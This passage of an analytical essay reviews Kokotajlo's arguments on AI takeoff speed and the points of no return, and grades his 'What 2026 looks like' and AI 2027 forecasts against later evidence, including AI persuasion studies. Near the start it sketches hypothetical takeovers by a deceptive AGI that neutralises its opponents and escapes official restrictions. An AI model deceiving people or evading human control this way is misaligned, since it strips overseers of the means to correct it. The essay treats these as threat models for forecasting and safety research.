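Kokotajlo also proposes another definition of slow takeoff. Takeoff is slow, he suggests, to the extent that the period before the first likely point of no return has these five features:

- **Warning shots:** smaller failures of AI happen first, and people can learn from them.
- **Heterogeneity:** the important AI systems differ from each other and aren't all copies of one model.
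- **Risk awareness:** many more people are very worried about AI.
- **Multipolarity:** progress is spread over many projects.
- **Craziness:** new technology has already made the world strange and hard to predict.

Kokotajlo admits that this definition is too vague to settle a bet, but he prefers it to a precise measure of the wrong thing. Two scenarios show how much the measures can differ.

In the first scenario, companies have invented robots and self-driving cars, but these take years to spread. Everyone is already alarmed about AI, there have been plenty of warning shots, and many projects compete. Then someone builds a deceptive AGI, which neutralises its opponents long before the robots affect world output. Soon afterwards, research speeds up so much that growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's five features but fast by Christiano's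 measure.

In the second scenario, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and works with a leading company to build one enormous system. It is as capable as a human, but an hour of its thought costs $10,000, or about $88 million for a continuous year. It is good at predicting people and quickly neutralises its opposition. However, it is far too expensive to transform the economy, and it needs time to overcome the restrictions officials put on it. Output therefore doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and economists would record a slow takeoff even though the system's opponents had lost near the start.

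### Europe before 1850

Kokotajlo uses the European empires as a precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output still seemed to be following its long-standing trend. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth accelerated sharply around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks the rest of the world had passed its point of no return by 1700, some 150 years before the boom. If events moved 10 to 100 times faster, that gap would shrink to between 15 years and 18 months.

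A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the economics, and argued that growth was already unusually fast well before 1700. Britain's population had been growing by 0.14% a year, which doubles a population in 500 years. Had the world grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, its population would have increased about 4,000-fold, while the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. The reader compared this to American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with the world becoming visibly crazy during the second doubling.

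Kokotajlo answered that his own figures showed faster growth in some earlier centuries, and that an observer would not have been confident of a change until 1700. But he granted that growth sustained for five centuries was more impressive, and that the leading countries were a better place to look than the whole world. He concluded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between growth and the point of no return.

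Europeans took the Americas with sailing ships, horses and guns, while the later boom came from newer technologies, steam engines and factories. This is another difficulty for Kokotajlo's argument about AI, which depends on a single technology bringing political power first and growth later. He noticed this when he wondered whether computers and the internet might correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine. Historians who doubt that Europeans dominated Asia before industrialisation would also put the point of no return there much later than 1700.

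### Christiano's reply

Christiano read the post and still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He told Kokotajlo that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies can therefore, in his view, deploy each version and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

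*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* later argued that AI could improve gradually yet barely affect output until it was nearly transformative. Christiano replied with an example in which AI can fully replace human workers, human output is 1, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, the total rises from 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth makes this a full doubling, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

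If AI output quadruples every year instead, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 0.5 to 2. In the four years before that, total output rises only from about 1 to 1.5, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI improved smoothly throughout.

Christiano raised his own probability of a fast takeoff in this sense from 30% to between 40% and 50%, nearly all of it in cases close to the boundary. Kokotajlo's figure was about 85%. By then even Christiano thought it close to an even chance that the four-year doubling would not come first, though in most of those cases he would still expect substantial growth beforehand. (Past economies are little help here. AI Impacts looked for precedents and found them between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when nobody was keeping accounts.)

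### What has AI done to output so far?

The best evidence from 2026 comes from software, where AI has gone furthest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers using autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together made 180% more commits (saved changes to a program), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

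Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people still having to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At a value this low, neither substitutes well for the other, so even unlimited AI-written code would increase releases by only a finite amount.

This supports Kokotajlo on one point. AI's abilities can improve enormously while output hardly grows, so ordinary growth figures were no reason in 2020, and are no reason in 2026, to think that powerful AI is far off. But the study covers one industry, leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and doesn't examine whether political danger would arrive sooner than growth.

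The same bottleneck also supports Christiano's view. He argued that even modest complementarity between humans and AI would slow takeoff considerably, and Demirer and colleagues found a lot of it. If AI research has to wait for people, as software releases do, the economy will have more time to grow before AI can do everything alone. The data don't favour either side on the main question of whether danger or growth comes first.

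### What to measure instead

Researchers now often measure AI's abilities directly, as Epoch AI does with its index. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This definition is based on what AI could automate, so it excludes the delay in deployment that worried Kokotajlo.

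Another proposal, from a LessWrong debate in 2023, is to track how much money general AI systems earn or cost before growth takes off. Its proponent assumed that, on the fast-takeoff view, the figure could fall anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with equal probability for each factor of ten. Anthropic's computing bill alone, at almost $40 billion a year, is 60% of the way along that logarithmic scale, which by this test would count as evidence for a slow takeoff. In the debate, his opponent replied that one can expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about the revenue of ordinary AI products.

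In a comment, Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills that could bring about a point of no return and finding a measure for each. Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, reported in its *Data Insights*, measures one such skill. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones on that index.

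## How accurate were the forecasts that Kokotajlo wrote out in detail?

In a comment in late 2021, Kokotajlo complained that the debate over takeoff, including his own posts, had been mostly "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's historical examples with examples of its own. He wanted more models of how events would cause one another. He mentioned *What 2026 looks like*, the scenario he had published that August, as a tentative example of something better.

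### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the most realistic history of 2022 he could, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid starting from an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most stories about the future do. He found the work humbling, and at several points he wrote something that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better. He expected reality to diverge quickly from his scenario, and invited anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate one they had written in 2021.

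These are the main events in the story:

- **2022:** Companies train large models on images and video as well as text and turn them into chatbots, which are fun but not very useful.
- **2023:** The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn the money back within a year or so. The hype is "insane".
- **2024:** Nobody trains anything much bigger, and the hype fades. The chip shortage eases while America and China fight over chips. Governments, campaigns and platforms use AI to shape opinion.
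- **2025:** AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Developers now care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before they answer.
- **2026:** AI assistants finally work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. World output grows no faster than before. The internet has split into a few territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda.

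ChatGPT was still fifteen months away when he published this.

### How a reader graded it

In early 2025 a LessWrong writer picked 35 predictions out of the entries for 2022 to 2024 and graded them in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year | Predictions graded | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
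| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's bottom row gives 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share of fully correct predictions falls from 78% to 50% to 44%, as expected when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The grader also rated the predictions' difficulty and considered every wrong one at least speculative, so Kokotajlo didn't miss anything that experts already agreed on.

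This is a rough test. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and had to score vague phrases like "The hype is building". Several scores changed after comments from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project. Judges can also disagree about the same prediction. The grader counted the prediction that there would be no much bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk, listed it among those that didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models that year.

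Other forecasts were more clearly wrong. Chatbot use kept growing quickly in 2024, and the chip shortage got worse because new factories took longer to build than Kokotajlo had assumed. The scenario also mentions Kamala Harris's election in passing, but Donald Trump won in 2024. *Introducing AI 2027* identifies two more errors, both in dates. America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not 2024, and AI succeeded at Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. The first error is mild, because the 2024 entry describes a chip battle already well under way.

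The Diplomacy prediction had the right outcome and roughly the right year but the wrong mechanism, which is a problem for a method that was supposed to supply mechanisms. In the story, training language models on games turns them into agents that can carry out tasks. Cicero, the system that succeeded at Diplomacy in 2022, did not lead to such agents. Kokotajlo recalls that it matched good human players only while they didn't know it was an AI, because people who knew could trick it. Useful agents came instead from training on mathematics, coding and web research.

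### The entries for 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo told Collier that events had followed his story more closely than even he expected. Its line about letting models work longer describes the reasoning models that companies began releasing in late 2024. As he predicted, safety researchers set traps to see whether AI systems would behave treacherously, and people argued about what the results meant. AI assistants also arrived when he predicted. Kokotajlo thinks he underestimated how many people would use chatbots, but he was right that the effect would not yet be visible in the growth of world output.

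Kokotajlo had also expected assistants to play video games with their users. He now says he should have done more arithmetic on the business side, because processing the images is expensive and the feature would bring in little money.

Kokotajlo also made a stranger prediction, "chatbot class consciousness". Users would keep asking chatbots about their feelings, and companies would find that flat denials made their products boring. The chatbots would end up with a consistent story about their pains, pleasures and political hopes. Companies did begin with flat denials, and some have since moved away from them. But Collier pointed out that Anthropic seems to have done so out of conviction rather than customer demand, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had put too much weight on market forces.

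The largest omission in Kokotajlo's 2026 entry is AI that speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. The grader had already remarked in 2025 that Kokotajlo's predictions about AI's abilities were, if anything, too cautious.

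His largest error in the other direction was about propaganda. In the story, by 2026 most people spend their time online in one of four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Western governments have become dysfunctional because their politicians have absorbed the same propaganda as everyone else. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this". People did found platforms with a political slant, but they didn't need AI for this, and plenty of left-wing users stayed on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. Kokotajlo suggests that technology companies either stopped wanting to steer their users' politics or changed sides.

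### The argument behind the propaganda forecast

Nine months before the scenario, Kokotajlo explained in *Persuasion Tools* why he expected AI to make propaganda stronger. Some of the tools he describes already existed in 2020, such as software that tests and targets campaign messages, and the feeds and search engines that choose what people read. Others were chatbots retrained to win users over, and "coaches" that advise people on how to persuade others. He also considered drugs that make people suggestible, and inputs designed to make their target switch sides. He presumed that such inputs would work only against AI systems, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it.

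None of this requires AGI, and he argued that small improvements would be enough to matter. His example was a tool that makes an idea spread at a 10% higher rate. If that advantage compounds, after 25 rounds of sharing the idea has about eleven times as many copies as a rival that started out equally popular. He expected gradual progress, better defences and a moderate decline in how well societies reason, not mass insanity. That decline would make it harder for societies to notice and solve problems with AI. He gave a 5% chance that this mattered more than AI alignment.

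Kokotajlo also predicted fewer and more powerful ideologies. A big movement has more money and data, so it can build better tools and use them on its own members to prevent splits. One reader objected that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave. That would still damage debate and leave fewer sources that all sides trust. Kokotajlo answered that perhaps he had been wrong to emphasise the number. He also came to think it was a mistake to use the phrase "AI takeover without AGI or agency" in the subtitle. He had mostly described people using AI on each other, in a way that could ruin public reasoning and so bring about a point of no return.

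When another reader turned the post into predictions for the following two years, Kokotajlo said in December 2021 that he was thinking of about five years. That period is nearly over.

### What experiments on AI persuasion found

He was right about AI's ability to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters increased agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI increased it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also raised over three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

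The AI was more persuasive because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were poor at telling which claims were false, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. These results are some evidence for Kokotajlo's earlier doubt that the truth would "rise to the top" if everyone had persuasive software.

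An idea spreads at a compounding rate only if the people who adopt it keep it long enough to pass it on, but the effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. They detected no effect on a new decision to donate after four and a half months.

The conversations also lasted a median of only 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to Kokotajlo's story, in which chatbots quietly nudge their users. Some of the 3,160 participants got a chatbot that argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for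 a single openly persuasive conversation. Since a chatbot can't make its users sit through such a conversation, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

One point could decide a close election if it held across a whole electorate and carried over into votes. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI persuasion outside experiments and found no evidence of it. In the scenario, campaigns use AI persuasion "a lot" before the 2024 election. Two years later, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described campaigns as still experimenting with AI text messages, and only sometimes to persuade.

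Neither experiment covers feeds or message testing. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that the best persuasion tools were not chatbots and perhaps never would be, so neither result necessarily refutes his argument. He told Collier that the real effect might be negligible, or might be as big as he had predicted without anyone realising. The second possibility is hard to reconcile with his own story, in which the effects were obvious.

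### The sequel

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *AI 2027*. In their story, AI agents become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, which leads to superintelligence during 2027. They wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for superintelligence, but their medians (the dates by which they gave it even odds) were later.

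In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. On the measures they could quantify, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, which they later revised to about 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading company was up to two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. They judged most of the scenario's other details to be on schedule.

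The headline figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives 75% or 84%. At 65%, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Kokotajlo has moved his forecast dates both much earlier and much later. The table combines AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* with the group's later updates. Some rows are not directly comparable because the milestones differ.

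| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers | mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | AI that could replace the best human AI researchers | even odds before 2029 |
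| November 2026 | AI that could replace the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |

METR's estimate was the main reason for the last change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, a speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, they had found the speed-up of research to be behind schedule. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this change at less than 4%. All of the update's authors now expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

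Kokotajlo spent much of the sequence disputing Paul Christiano's picture of a slow takeoff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, though many others remain sceptical.

### From capabilities to takeover

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his track record should lead her to believe the frightening second half of *AI 2027*. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

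Kokotajlo's record should lend some credibility to his next forecast. An AI takeover would require very capable AI, and he foresaw the path from text predictors to chatbots to reasoning models to agents when most people would have called it science fiction. "It sounds like science fiction" is therefore a poor objection to his next forecast. Some of the credit belongs to others, since he remembers people at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him in 2021 that the story seemed about right.

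But his forecasts of an AI takeover can't be checked yet. His unfinished draft for 2027 included one, and he stopped there partly because he found it difficult and confusing to write about. *AI 2027* also depends on more predictions being right, including predictions about new kinds of AI and automated research. A forecaster with an independent 80% chance of being right about each step will get three in a row right about half the time, and six about a quarter of the time.

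A takeover also depends on what AI systems try to do and on how governments, companies and voters respond. The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical predictions were more accurate than his predictions about society, and the 2026 entry fits that pattern. AI became more persuasive than champion debaters, but the political breakdown he expected persuasive AI to cause has not happened. Forecasts of takeover rely on the same kind of inference, from what AI can do to what will happen to the people around it.
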